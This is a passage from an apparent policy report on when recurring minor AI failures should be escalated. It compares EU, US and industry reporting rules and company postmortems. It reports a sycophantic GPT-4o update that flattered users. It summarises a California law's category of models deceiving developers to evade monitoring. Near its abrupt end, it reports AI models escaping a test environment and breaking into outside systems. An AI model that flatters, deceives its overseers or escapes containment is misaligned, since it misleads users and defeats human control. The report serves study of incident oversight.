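However, almost every harm is partly permanent. A customer never gets back an hour spent arguing about a refund, for example. The researchers acknowledge that people may also disagree about when repair becomes too expensive to count as possible. A permanent loss can also be small, such as $40. Irreversibility is therefore a better reason to act quickly than to raise the severity level, unless the harm is also large.

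Who was harmed is a stronger ground for reclassification. AI Forensics, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), analyzed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found that 2% appeared to show people aged 18 or younger. The scale in the stress test put sexualized images of children and adults at the same level, although the law treats them very differently. MIT's tracker has a separate category for child sexual exploitation, which should help.

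Gomez and colleagues propose raising an incident's severity when it affects vulnerable people. They point out that some developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental health problems. But these estimates are sometimes wrong, and a company that doesn't make them would have to start guessing sensitive facts about its customers. On a large service, almost every recurring failure will affect somebody vulnerable, so the rule could raise almost every rating.

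The marketplace could often judge how serious an error is by the product instead of the customer. An error about returning a wheelchair is likely to matter more than one about returning a phone case, and staff can see which item was involved without building a profile of the customer.

### Failed fixes and failed safeguards

A failure that returns after a fix suggests that engineers misunderstood the cause or didn't finish the repair. Waymo's vehicles, for example, kept passing stopped school buses after a software update. X's restriction of Grok's image feature on 8 January was also only a partial fix. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that people in minimal attire appeared in fewer than 10% of sampled images by 13 and 14 January, down from about half. But Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images than X.

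INES allows a higher rating for a repeated event only if there is evidence that the operator took too little care to learn from the first event or correct the problem. The manual lists this as a sign of poor safety culture, one of three factors that can raise a rating. The others are inadequate procedures and a common cause that could disable several safeguards together. In the coolant example, an interlock had failed, routine checks didn't cover it, and the deficiency was already known. The rating therefore went back up from Level 0 to Level 1.

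Under INES, these factors can raise a rating by only one level in total, and never above Level 3. The limit keeps raters from counting the same weakness several times. One level is still a substantial change, since each represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity. But the limit also means that a fifth repetition raises the rating no more than a second, so a company dealing with a recurring failure would still need to track the total harm.

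A fix can also work but appear to have failed. If engineers remove the old policy page and the assistant then refuses a return because it misread the current one, the repair still worked. Treating such cases as failed fixes would discourage companies from announcing repairs. The marketplace can reduce the ambiguity by writing down in advance what a fix should achieve. If removing the page should end all errors from that page, one more is enough to reopen the case. If an update should only halve weekly reports from 8 to 4, about one week in five would still have 6 or more, so one such week wouldn't show that the update had failed.

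Safeguards can fail without causing harm. On INES, Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" even when there was no harm, so its definition is broader than the one used for AI here. In one of the INES manual's examples, a plant discovers that all its emergency diesel generators were out of order for a month while the reactor was running. Outside power never failed, so the plant never needed them. The event would still probably be Level 3 if there was no other protection, because power cuts are common enough that an accident was fairly likely.

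The marketplace might find that a software fault had left employee approval for refunds above $500 switched off for three weeks. The fault deserves more attention than another $40 error, even if the assistant made no expensive mistakes in that time. This approach risks penalizing companies that test their safeguards often, since they will find more faults. INES largely avoids this by giving Level 0 to a single fault found in a scheduled test when backups are available.

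### Harms that never stop

Some harms have no starting event. Chatbots, for example, contribute to some users' psychological distress every week, and developers have published estimates of how many users show warning signs. The framework's sixth criterion doesn't work for such harms, because a chatbot used worldwide will always be harming people in more than one country, so the criterion would always call for escalation. Officials would receive the same alert every week and couldn't tell from it whether the harm was getting worse.

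Under a tolerance, the test is whether harm has passed a limit set in advance, not whether any harm exists. Gomez and colleagues take the idea from finance, where banks expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a limit. The Bank of England also requires firms to decide how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. For AI, the researchers recommend first agreeing on definitions, then measuring continuously, and then setting limits. OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things, so one limit could not apply to both.

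Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, also call for "acceptable baselines" for continuing harms, including non-consensual deepfakes. This wording could lead readers to accept the usual amount of harm, which may be far too high. For sexual images of children, the only defensible tolerance is zero. Even for milder harms, a company could treat a tolerance as permission to do nothing until the harm reaches the limit. It should therefore keep repairing the failure below the limit and set a date for lowering the limit.

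### A tolerance for refund errors

If one customer in ten reports an error, the marketplace's assistant makes about 80 errors a week. Over four weeks, 320 customers lose $40 each, or $12,800 in total. Suppose the company's staff can find and repay at most 500 customers in that time. A reasonable limit is then 500 affected customers every four weeks, because above that the company would fall behind on repayments. A second limit could be $20,000, the total those 500 customers would lose. Passing either limit would require a senior manager to act, for example by sending refund questions to employees until engineers have fixed the problem.

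| Four-week period | Customers affected | Total loss | Limit passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual level | 320 | $12,800 | Neither |
| Bad update doubles the error rate | 640 | $25,600 | Both |
| Traffic doubles at the usual rate | 640 | $25,600 | Both |
| Each error costs $100 | 320 | $32,000 | Money |
| Many errors of $10 each | 1,000 | $10,000 | People |

More traffic or a higher cost per error can push the company over the tolerance even if the failure rate stays the same. A single customer's $5,000 loss would not, so the company still needs to rate individual errors.

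The marketplace would have to estimate the number of affected customers from reports. If one in ten reports the error, the limit of 500 customers corresponds to 50 reports in four weeks, compared with the usual 32. At the usual error rate, the count would exceed 50 by chance in only about one four-week period in 850. If errors doubled, it would exceed 50 about 96% of the time. But if only one affected customer in twenty reported the error, the usual 32 reports would mean 640 affected customers, and the company would have passed its limit without knowing. It should check the reporting share regularly, for instance by having staff review a sample of refund conversations.

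### How a risk matrix can rank failures wrongly

A tolerance applies to one failure at a time. To compare many failures, companies often use a risk matrix, a grid that combines how often something happens with how much harm it does. The marketplace's might look like this:

| Failures a year | Under $50 each | $50 to $500 each | Over $500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Medium | High | High |
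| 100 to 10,000 | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 100 | Low | Low | Medium |

At 80 a week, the assistant makes 4,160 refund errors a year. Each costs the customer $40, so their rating is Low. If the assistant also misquoted the delivery fee for furniture 150 times a year, at $60 each, that failure would be rated Medium. But customers would lose $166,400 a year to refund errors and only $9,000 to wrong delivery fees. A manager who followed the matrix would deal with the delivery fees first, even though they do less than an eighteenth of the harm.

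In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox described how a risk matrix can put very different risks in the same cell and rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Its rankings can be worse than random when frequent failures tend to be mild and severe ones rare, which is probably the case for many AI products.

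Moving the boundaries only changes which failures are underrated. If the first column ended at $30, refund errors would become Medium, but frequent $29 errors would be underrated instead. As with wide severity levels, a failure can also grow substantially before its matrix rating changes. Refund errors could double to 8,320 a year and still be rated Low.

Matrices remain popular because they are quick and don't require exact figures. Using one is reasonable when the figures don't exist, as with an insulting answer or a leaked address. But the marketplace can estimate both numbers for refund errors, and multiplying them takes no longer than finding the right cell.

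## Laws that treat repeated minor incidents as a serious one

A company that sets its own limit on refund errors can raise it when it becomes inconvenient, but in a few industries EU law specifies when companies must report a run of minor incidents to a regulator. Under finance and cybersecurity rules, related incidents count as one large incident if their total is big enough. Medical-device rules require manufacturers to report a significant rise in minor incidents, even if the total is small.

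A running total and a test for a rise detect different failures. If the marketplace's assistant makes 80 refund errors a week for years, the rate never rises, so only a running total could lead to a report. If errors jump from 80 to 160 a week, a test for a rise could detect the change within weeks, while the total might never reach a high threshold. Most AI-specific laws use neither approach.

### Adding up incidents in finance

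Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, payment companies and other EU financial firms to report "major" incidents involving their information and communication technology. Unlike the AI schemes, DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event, or a series of linked events, that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services.

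The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds. A major incident has to affect critical services. It must also either involve a malicious break-in that could lead to data loss, or meet at least two of these conditions:

- It affects more than 10% of a service's clients or more than 100,000 of them, or passes similar limits for transactions and business partners.
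- It costs the firm more than €100,000.
- It lasts more than 24 hours, or takes down technology behind critical functions for more than two.
- It affects two or more EU countries.
- It damages or exposes data in a way that interferes with the firm's business objectives or legal duties.
- It harms the firm's reputation, for example through press coverage or repeated complaints from different clients.

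Under Article 8(2), incidents that are too small to qualify alone count as one major incident if they have happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the conditions above.

Suppose a bank's AI assistant wrongly tells customers that they can't dispute a card payment, and the bank later pays each of them €40. One such error is trivial, but 2,501 of them in six months, all from the same fault, would cost the bank just over €100,000. Repeated complaints from different customers would also meet the reputation condition. Together, the errors would count as a major incident if handling disputes is a critical service and wrong advice qualifies as an incident.

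The regulation adds incidents together on the grounds that recurring incidents with a similar cause can indicate "significant deficiencies and weaknesses" in how a firm manages incidents and risk. By that reasoning, a fault that returns five times after five repairs is worrying even if it costs €2,000 each time and the total harm is small. Article 8(2) would not classify these incidents as major, however, because together they still have to reach the threshold for a major incident.

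### How the finance rule changed after consultation

The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and financial markets, published a draft of the rule for comment in *CP Draft RTS on classification of ICT incidents* (2023). The final version covers fewer firms and makes it harder for an incident to qualify as major, but it also counts incidents over a longer period and makes it easier to link them.

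| | 2023 draft | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | 3 months | 6 months |
| What the incidents must share | Apparent root cause, and similar nature and impact | Apparent root cause |
| Critical services | One possible criterion among several | Required in every case |
| Limit on clients affected | Over 10%, or over 50,000 | Over 10%, or over 100,000 |
| When firms must look for recurrence | No set schedule | Every month |
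| Exempt firms | None | Microenterprises and some other, mostly small, firms |

Removing "similar nature and impact" matters for failures like the marketplace's old policy page, which produced three kinds of wrong answer. Under the draft, a firm could have argued that these were separate incidents, but the final rule would group them.

The longer window catches slower failures, such as a fault that appears every four months, which would never have happened twice within the draft's three months. The ESAs had considered a window of up to 12 months for organizations such as trading venues and credit rating agencies, which tend to have fewer recurring incidents, but the final rule uses six months for everyone it covers.

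Under the draft, an incident could meet the "critical services" threshold only if the firm had escalated it to senior management. This condition would have filtered out trivial incidents, but it would also have given staff a reason not to tell their managers about a problem, since doing so could create a duty to report it. The final rule sensibly drops the condition.

The monthly check is a compromise between speed and workload. In their consultation, the ESAs acknowledged that firms might need new systems or staff to track recurring incidents, but expected the extra burden to be small because DORA already requires firms to log and classify incidents. Staff can review the log once a month instead of recalculating every total after each minor fault. However, if a group of incidents passes the threshold on 2 March and the next check is on 31 March, nobody may notice for 29 days.

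Once a firm classifies an incident as major, it normally has four hours to send an initial notification, then 72 hours to send a fuller report. Under the European Commission's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025), it reports the recurring incidents together instead of sending a form for each. The firm can also lower the classification later (European Commission, 2025, preamble), which should make firms less reluctant to report before they are sure that the incidents share a cause.

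### What the first year of reports reveals

There is little public evidence of how often the finance rule turns minor incidents into a major one. The ESAs' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents but doesn't identify which of them were recurring minor incidents counted together. About 16% met the reputation condition, which includes repeated complaints, but press coverage of a single incident also meets it.

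The cost figures suggest that many firms struggle to work out what a major outage cost, so they are unlikely to have a reliable running total for hundreds of €40 errors. Almost 40% of the reports gave no costs, another 10% or so gave less than €1,000, and 15% left the field blank. The ESAs suspect that some firms wrongly leave out staff time. They had already seen that payment companies almost never used the equivalent criterion under earlier rules and generally found it too complex.

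Each firm also adds up only its own incidents, so small errors spread across many firms might never reach the threshold at any of them, as with the model shared by a hundred shops. The ESAs found that 29% of major incidents began with a failure at an outside supplier. A large shared failure, by contrast, produces many reports. An outage of the eurozone's main payment system in February 2025 caused a spike in reports because every firm that it seriously affected had to send one.

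### The cybersecurity rule

A similar rule could apply to the marketplace, even though it isn't a financial firm. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) covers online marketplaces, search engines, social networks, cloud services and several other digital businesses. It specifies which incidents are "significant" under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law. Companies must report significant incidents to the authorities, with an early warning within 24 hours. The regulation has been in force since November 2024, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth.

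The European Commission's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) has the same structure as the finance rule. Incidents count as one significant incident if they have happened at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and together pass a threshold. An annex to the regulation requires companies to check for recurring incidents every quarter, so detecting them can take longer than in finance.

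The European Commission's *Article 3 Significant incidents* (2024) adds up only the financial losses from repeated incidents. The company's total direct loss must exceed €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. Twenty minor injuries or small data leaks from one fault would not add up to a significant incident unless the company lost that much.

A single incident is significant, even without any financial loss, if it is capable of causing a death or considerable damage to someone's health. The company must report such an incident the first time it happens. Advice to keep using a recalled charger could meet that test, if it counts as an incident under the law.

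### Is wrong refund advice an incident?

The regulation defines an incident in terms of security, as an event that compromises the "availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data, or of services offered through a network or information system (European Commission, 2024). When the assistant gives wrong refund advice, the website is running, nobody has broken in and no private data has leaked, so the argument that this is an incident has to rest on integrity.

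An incident doesn't need to involve an attacker. The regulation's preamble tells companies to protect their systems against system failures and human error as well as malicious acts. Reporting in finance, where the definition also refers to security, supports this reading. Half of the major incidents that financial firms reported in 2025 came from system failures or malfunctions, and only 10% were cybersecurity incidents.

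Whether the wrong advice counts as a loss of integrity probably depends on its cause. If a synchronization fault replaced the current refund policy with an old one, the assistant's data was corrupted, and it is reasonable to call this a loss of integrity. If the assistant misread the correct policy, the data was intact, and the marketplace would have to argue that the advice service itself had lost its integrity because its answers were unreliable. That reading is possible, but it broadens a security term so much that every poor search result could also count as an incident.

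Shutting down the assistant might be easier to classify than its wrong answers. The regulation's preamble gives a chat function as an example of a feature whose loss can make a service partly unavailable. The criteria for online marketplaces, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 11*, include limited availability that affects more than 5% of EU users or more than 1 million of them, whichever is smaller. A marketplace that suddenly disabled its assistant to protect customers might therefore have to report the loss of the chat function, even if it had no duty to report the wrong answers. Scheduled maintenance is exempt, but an emergency shutdown probably isn't.

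### Three refund episodes worth €200,000 each

Suppose the synchronization fault does count as an incident. It occurs in January, March and May, and each time the assistant wrongly tells 5,000 customers that they can't return an item. The marketplace pays each customer €40, so each episode costs it €200,000. Its annual turnover is over €10 million, so €500,000 is the lower of the two limits.

No episode is significant alone, and after March the total is only €400,000. In May it reaches €600,000. All three episodes happened within six months and had the same apparent cause, so together they are one significant incident. Small changes to the facts would alter the result:

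| Change | Loss that counts | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| None | €600,000 | Yes, from May |
| The March episode had a different cause | €400,000 | No |
| The company repays only half the customers | €300,000 | No |
| Annual turnover is €6 million | €600,000, against a limit of €300,000 | Yes, from March |
| The third episode comes in August | €400,000 or €600,000 | Unclear |

The August case is unclear because the regulation requires incidents to have occurred "at least twice within 6 months". January and March are within six months of each other, and so are March and August, so a literal reading lets the company add all three incidents together. A stricter reading requires every incident in the total to fall within one six-month window, which excludes the January one. The stricter reading is easier to apply, but the literal one would allow a chain of incidents to continue for years, which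 might be appropriate for a fault that keeps coming back.

The phrase "apparent root cause" is also open to interpretation. An engineer might attribute January to a failed synchronization and March to an expired password that stopped the synchronization. These count as two causes, but the company could also describe both as one: "nobody checked that the policy was current". A company that wanted to avoid reporting could choose the narrower descriptions. It would be fairer to treat the episodes as having the same cause if one repair would have prevented them all, as an automatic check of the policy's date would have done here.

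The repayment case shows a bigger weakness in the regulation, which counts what the company loses, including compensation, staff time and lost revenue, but not what customers lose. If the marketplace repaid nobody, customers would still have lost €600,000, but the company's own loss might be close to zero. The regulation also includes incidents "capable of causing" a loss, so a regulator could argue that the company should count compensation it owes but hasn't paid. Even so, a company that repays its customers is more likely to reach the threshold than one that doesn't.

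Ordinary refund errors would fall well short of €500,000. At 80 errors a week and €40 each, the marketplace would pay €83,200 in six months if it found and repaid every affected customer. It would need about six times as many errors to pass that amount. If it repaid only the one customer in ten who complained, it would pay €8,320.

### Trend reports for medical devices

A trend report is a notice to a regulator that non-serious incidents have become significantly more frequent or more severe. Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (European Parliament and Council, 2017), has required manufacturers to send these reports since May 2021. The article also covers expected side effects, which a manufacturer might otherwise dismiss because the instructions already mention them.

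Manufacturers must commit themselves in advance to three things:

- **A baseline.** The technical documentation states how often each kind of incident should occur over a specific period, and how severe it should be.
- **A method.** The plan for monitoring the device after sale describes how the manufacturer will decide whether a rise is statistically significant.
- **An observation period.** The same plan states the period over which the manufacturer will look for a rise.

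Fixing these beforehand prevents a company from choosing them to suit its results, just as it would with the marketplace's grouping keys. Suppose a company that makes adhesive patches expects 20 mild rashes a quarter and uses the three-sigma rule. Its limit is 33.4, so 35 rashes in a quarter is a significant rise, and the company can't avoid that finding by switching to a yearly average.

A significant rise must be reported only if it could significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks, and has led or may lead to risks that are unacceptable given the benefits. Patients might accept 35 rashes from patches that deliver an important heart drug, but not from patches that only smooth wrinkles. The marketplace could use a similar test, since a wrong answer about a return matters less if the customer can easily reach a person who will correct it.

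The benefit-risk condition keeps trivial changes from reaching regulators, but it leaves the first judgment to the manufacturer, which has an interest in finding that the benefits still outweigh the risks. The authorities can assess a trend report themselves, but only after they receive one. A manufacturer can also set a high baseline. If the patch company had predicted 40 rashes a quarter, 35 would be fewer than expected.

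A parallel law for diagnostic tests gives manufacturers less reason to overstate their expected error rates. It also requires them to report any significant increase in expected wrong results compared with the test's stated performance, without the additional benefit-risk condition. A manufacturer that overstated its error rate to avoid reports would have to offer customers a test that looked worse than its competitors'. AI companies could do the same by publishing the error rate they expect for a task and reporting when the actual rate is significantly higher.

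### What the draft guidance adds

The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the EU countries' device authorities, set out in its 2025 draft how trend reporting should work in practice. Several of its examples are about harm that would receive a low grade each time:

- Abdominal pain and nausea become more common in the first weeks after doctors implant a contraceptive coil.
- More than 5% of runs of a cholesterol test produce invalid results.
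- False positives from a vitamin B12 test lead to unnecessary injections.
- False negatives from a urine test delay the discovery of early kidney problems.

In another example, an incident that causes only minor harm moves from "remote" to "occasional" on the manufacturer's probability scale. The harm per incident hasn't changed, but the manufacturer should consider a trend report.

The draft groups incidents by what happened, while the finance and cybersecurity rules group them by cause. Each trend report must cover a single type of event, and a new type needs a separate report. If the suspected cause changes, for example from a faulty component to poor storage, the manufacturer updates the existing report. Grouping by event suits AI failures whose causes are unknown at first, but it would not have shown the rise in errors from the marketplace's old policy page, which was visible only in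 the counts by cause.

Device manufacturers should count events worldwide, then notify the authorities in each participating country where events occurred. They may also report on a group of devices together when the same kind of event affects all of them. A similar approach would be useful when many products use the same AI model.

New kinds of failure have no baseline. Under the draft, manufacturers should analyze an unexpected event, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and add an expected frequency to the documentation, so that they can later test for a rise above that frequency. This procedure works if new failures are rare. A general-purpose assistant can fail in so many ways that its developer would constantly be setting baselines from very little data, and would risk treating a new problem as normal each time.

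A trend report can also be slow. Article 88 sets no deadline in days, and the draft says manufacturers should send the initial report only after a preliminary analysis that covers possible causes and whether the risk is acceptable. This analysis reduces false alarms, but a manufacturer that can't find the cause could keep analyzing while patients continue to have rashes. The draft is clearer about when a corrective action can count as effective, for example when the number of events has fallen below the threshold and no new countries are reporting them.

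The draft's opening page misleadingly includes a standard statement that the group has endorsed it. The draft was still numbered "MDCG 2025-X", and several links were placeholders. The consultancy Casus Consulting warned that the final version might differ. A late-2025 version of the European Commission's *Guidance* page, which lists endorsed documents, did not include it. Companion guidance on monitoring devices after sale did come out in December 2025, as IPN's *MDCG 2025-10* records. Manufacturers should therefore treat the trend-reporting examples as a draft unless they find an endorsed version, although Article 88 is binding either way.

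### The EU's AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to one of four outcomes, which the European Commission (2025) repeats in its draft guidance on the article:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
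- an infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The OECD's definition of a serious incident includes a "series of events", but the EU's doesn't. Article 73 of the EU AI Act has no procedure for adding minor incidents together. Providers must collect data on how their systems perform after release, so they may well notice a rise in minor incidents, but the rise doesn't by itself create a duty to report under Article 73.

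Scale and frequency matter in only some parts of the draft guidance. An infringement of fundamental rights has to be large-scale to be reportable, and a footnote on judging seriousness also mentions scale and frequency. Without the large-scale requirement, a recruitment system that unlawfully rejected one applicant could trigger a report. The requirement leaves the provider to decide how many rejections make an infringement large-scale, over what period, and whether they belong together. A provider that assessed each rejection separately would never find a large-scale infringement.

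The Act's definition of a "widespread infringement" comes closer to a grouping rule. It includes unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in at least two EU countries other than the one where it originated or took place. It also covers conduct with common features, such as the same unlawful practice, that one operator carries out at the same time in at least three countries. Providers have two days to report a widespread infringement, compared with 15 for most serious incidents and 10 for a death. But the test depends on how many countries are involved rather than how often the conduct is repeated, so a practice that harmed 50,000 people in Germany alone might not qualify even though one that harmed a few hundred across three countries could.

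None of this applies yet. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. Article 73's reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it depends on those dates too. Even then, the marketplace's assistant would not be covered, because answering questions about refunds isn't one of the high-risk uses.

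### General-purpose models and US state laws

The AI Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

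The code covers patterns only in reports of serious incidents. Such a report should describe any patterns from the developer's monitoring that seem connected to the incident, such as data on near misses, which could help investigators find earlier warnings. But a developer with 10,000 similar near misses and no serious incident would have nothing to report under that commitment.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is further from an aggregation rule. It requires frontier developers, which train the most powerful models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. There are four kinds:

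- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

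SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a "single incident" involving certain dangerous conduct. This wording rules out adding up small harms. At $40 each, 25 million wrong refund answers would cost customers $1 billion, but they would be neither a single incident nor the kind of conduct the law covers. Repetition could matter more for deception, since evading monitoring every week is stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than doing so once. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to combine weaker cases.

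New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor who can read a developer's incident log might notice a recurring failure that never met the threshold for a report. That would be a useful side effect, but developers would still need a rule for when to combine incidents.

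These state laws aim at disasters, so it makes sense that they leave out refund errors. But they also leave out moderate harms that add up. A chatbot that repeatedly gives moderately harmful medical or financial advice to thousands of people could do a great deal of damage without ever causing a critical safety incident.

### Industry rules that already cover AI products

Some AI products already fall under the older rules. Software that looks for fractures in X-rays is usually a medical device, so its manufacturer has to watch for trends. If the software began to miss more hairline fractures, and most patients' treatment was only briefly delayed, each case might be non-serious, but a significant rise could still require a trend report. Once Article 73 applies, it will limit AI Act reports about such devices to infringements of fundamental rights, and the medical-device rules will continue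 to cover health harm.

A bank's assistant is part of the bank's technology, so DORA applies to it as it does to the bank's other software. The marketplace's assistant falls under the cybersecurity rule. In both cases the law covers the company that runs the assistant, even if a supplier built the model. To recognize a shared cause, the company therefore needs a contract that requires the supplier to share information such as when it changed the model and whether other customers have reported the same error.

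Whether a law treats repeated minor incidents as a serious one depends more on the industry than on the harm. If the same model gave the same kind of wrong answer in three products, a bank might have to add the errors together, a device manufacturer might have to test whether they are increasing, and a travel agency might have to do neither.

### The rules compared

| Law | Who reports | When minor incidents become reportable | Applies from |
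|---|---|---|---|
| EU finance rule, Article 8(2) | Financial firms, except some small ones | At least two in six months, with the same apparent root cause, together meet the test for a major incident | January 2025 |
| EU cybersecurity rule, Article 4 | Online marketplaces, cloud services, search engines and others | As in finance, but the total must pass a limit on the company's own financial loss | November 2024 |
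| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 88 | Device manufacturers | A statistically significant rise in frequency or severity that could make the risks unacceptable | May 2021 |
| EU diagnostic test rules | Test manufacturers | As for devices, or a significant rise in expected wrong results above the stated performance | May 2022 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | No rule for totals or trends; the draft guidance considers scale for rights infringements | December 2027 or August 2028 |
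| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it | Never alone; related patterns go into reports of serious incidents | August 2025 for the legal duties behind it |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | No rule for totals or trends | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No rule for totals or trends | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | No rule for totals or trends | January 2027 |

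## How AI companies re-rate their own recurring failures

Outside the few industries with such rules, a recurring AI failure gets a higher rating only if someone at the company decides it should. Companies seldom describe these decisions, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of several. Because the companies wrote them, these accounts contain more detail about dates and technical causes than about who argued for what.

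### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update.

The first warning came before the launch, when some of the OpenAI experts who talk with every new model thought this one felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But the model generally did well on OpenAI's pre-launch tests, none of which tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update and later said that doing so was "the wrong call".

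The users' approval was poor evidence about this fault, because people often like flattery. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this probably made the model more agreeable. The same bias therefore affected the training and the trial that should have caught the problem.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company could move this fast partly because the update reached everyone at almost the same time, so the complaints arrived together. If a model became slightly more flattering with each of ten updates, there would be no such burst of complaints, and the previous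 version would be almost as bad.

A reviewer would probably rate a single flattering answer Negligible. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the flattery had led one user in 100,000 to make a seriously harmful decision, that would have been 5,000 people in a week.

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating problems with a model's behavior, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. The new rule would have given the uneasy testers more weight, but it is hard to apply. Testers probably have doubts about many models that turn out fine, and OpenAI didn't specify how many testers have to object or who can overrule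 them.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes to the model that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. Reviewing changes one at a time can miss their combined effect, as can rating incidents one at a time.

### Misrouted requests at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to three separate infrastructure bugs. One of them mistakenly sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for longer inputs. From August 5, it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how engineers spread work across servers caused many more requests to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of requests, 20 times the original share.

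At first, the complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, when it noticed that complaints were becoming more frequent and more persistent. By then the bug had been active for about three weeks. Anthropic re-rated the problem because reports increased, which would also have changed the rating under the statistical tests described earlier, but the underlying share of bad answers had been level for most of that time.

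Anthropic's tests didn't reveal the problem. In a passage quoted by the marketing firm Winsome Marketing, the company admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose, as an invented example, that a test has 1,000 questions, the model normally gets 80% of them right, and the bug spoils half of the correct answers it affects. If the bug affects 0.8% of requests, the score falls by about 0.3 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3. If the bug affects 16% of requests, the score falls by 6.4 points, which is easy to see. But the test can detect a drop only if its questions go through the same faulty routing as customers' requests. To address both problems, Anthropic planned to develop tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and to run them continuously on the systems that customers use.

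The complaints were also hard to interpret, because the three bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problems looked at first like ordinary variation in performance. Grouping the complaints by symptom would have produced several small groups, and nobody could group them by cause until engineers had found the bugs. Engineers were still finding affected models on September 12, when Anthropic added an older model to the list in *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the problem.

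In early September, Anthropic told customers that the routing bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with a greater impact from August 29. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the notice in a blog post, *Anthropic status* (2025). Many people would call both 0.8% and 16% a small percentage, so customers could not tell how much worse the problem had become. Those figures came out about a week later.

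The next spring, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for six weeks about widely varying symptoms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The complaints again had three unrelated causes, each affecting different users at different times. This time the causes were changes to the product. The underlying models worked normally, so tests of the models alone would probably have found nothing.

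The two episodes were caused by six different faults, none of which recurred. But in both, Anthropic took weeks to work out that several small faults were behind scattered complaints. That slow detection is itself a recurring failure, and fixing the six faults does not make the next one quicker to detect. A company should therefore record how long it took to notice each problem and escalate if the delays don't get shorter.

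OpenAI has since tried a method that might help with scattered complaints. According to a post on its alignment research blog, it used language models to find conversations in which the user's mood deteriorated, look for a cause in what ChatGPT did, and sort the results into common themes. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. The method suits faults that annoy people, such as the marketplace's refund errors when customers notice them. It would be much worse at finding sycophancy, which tends to improve users' moods.

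### How Anthropic revised its account of the 2026 test incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| July 24 | Found three incidents in 141,006 test runs |
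| July 27 | Notified its testing partner and began contacting the three affected organizations |
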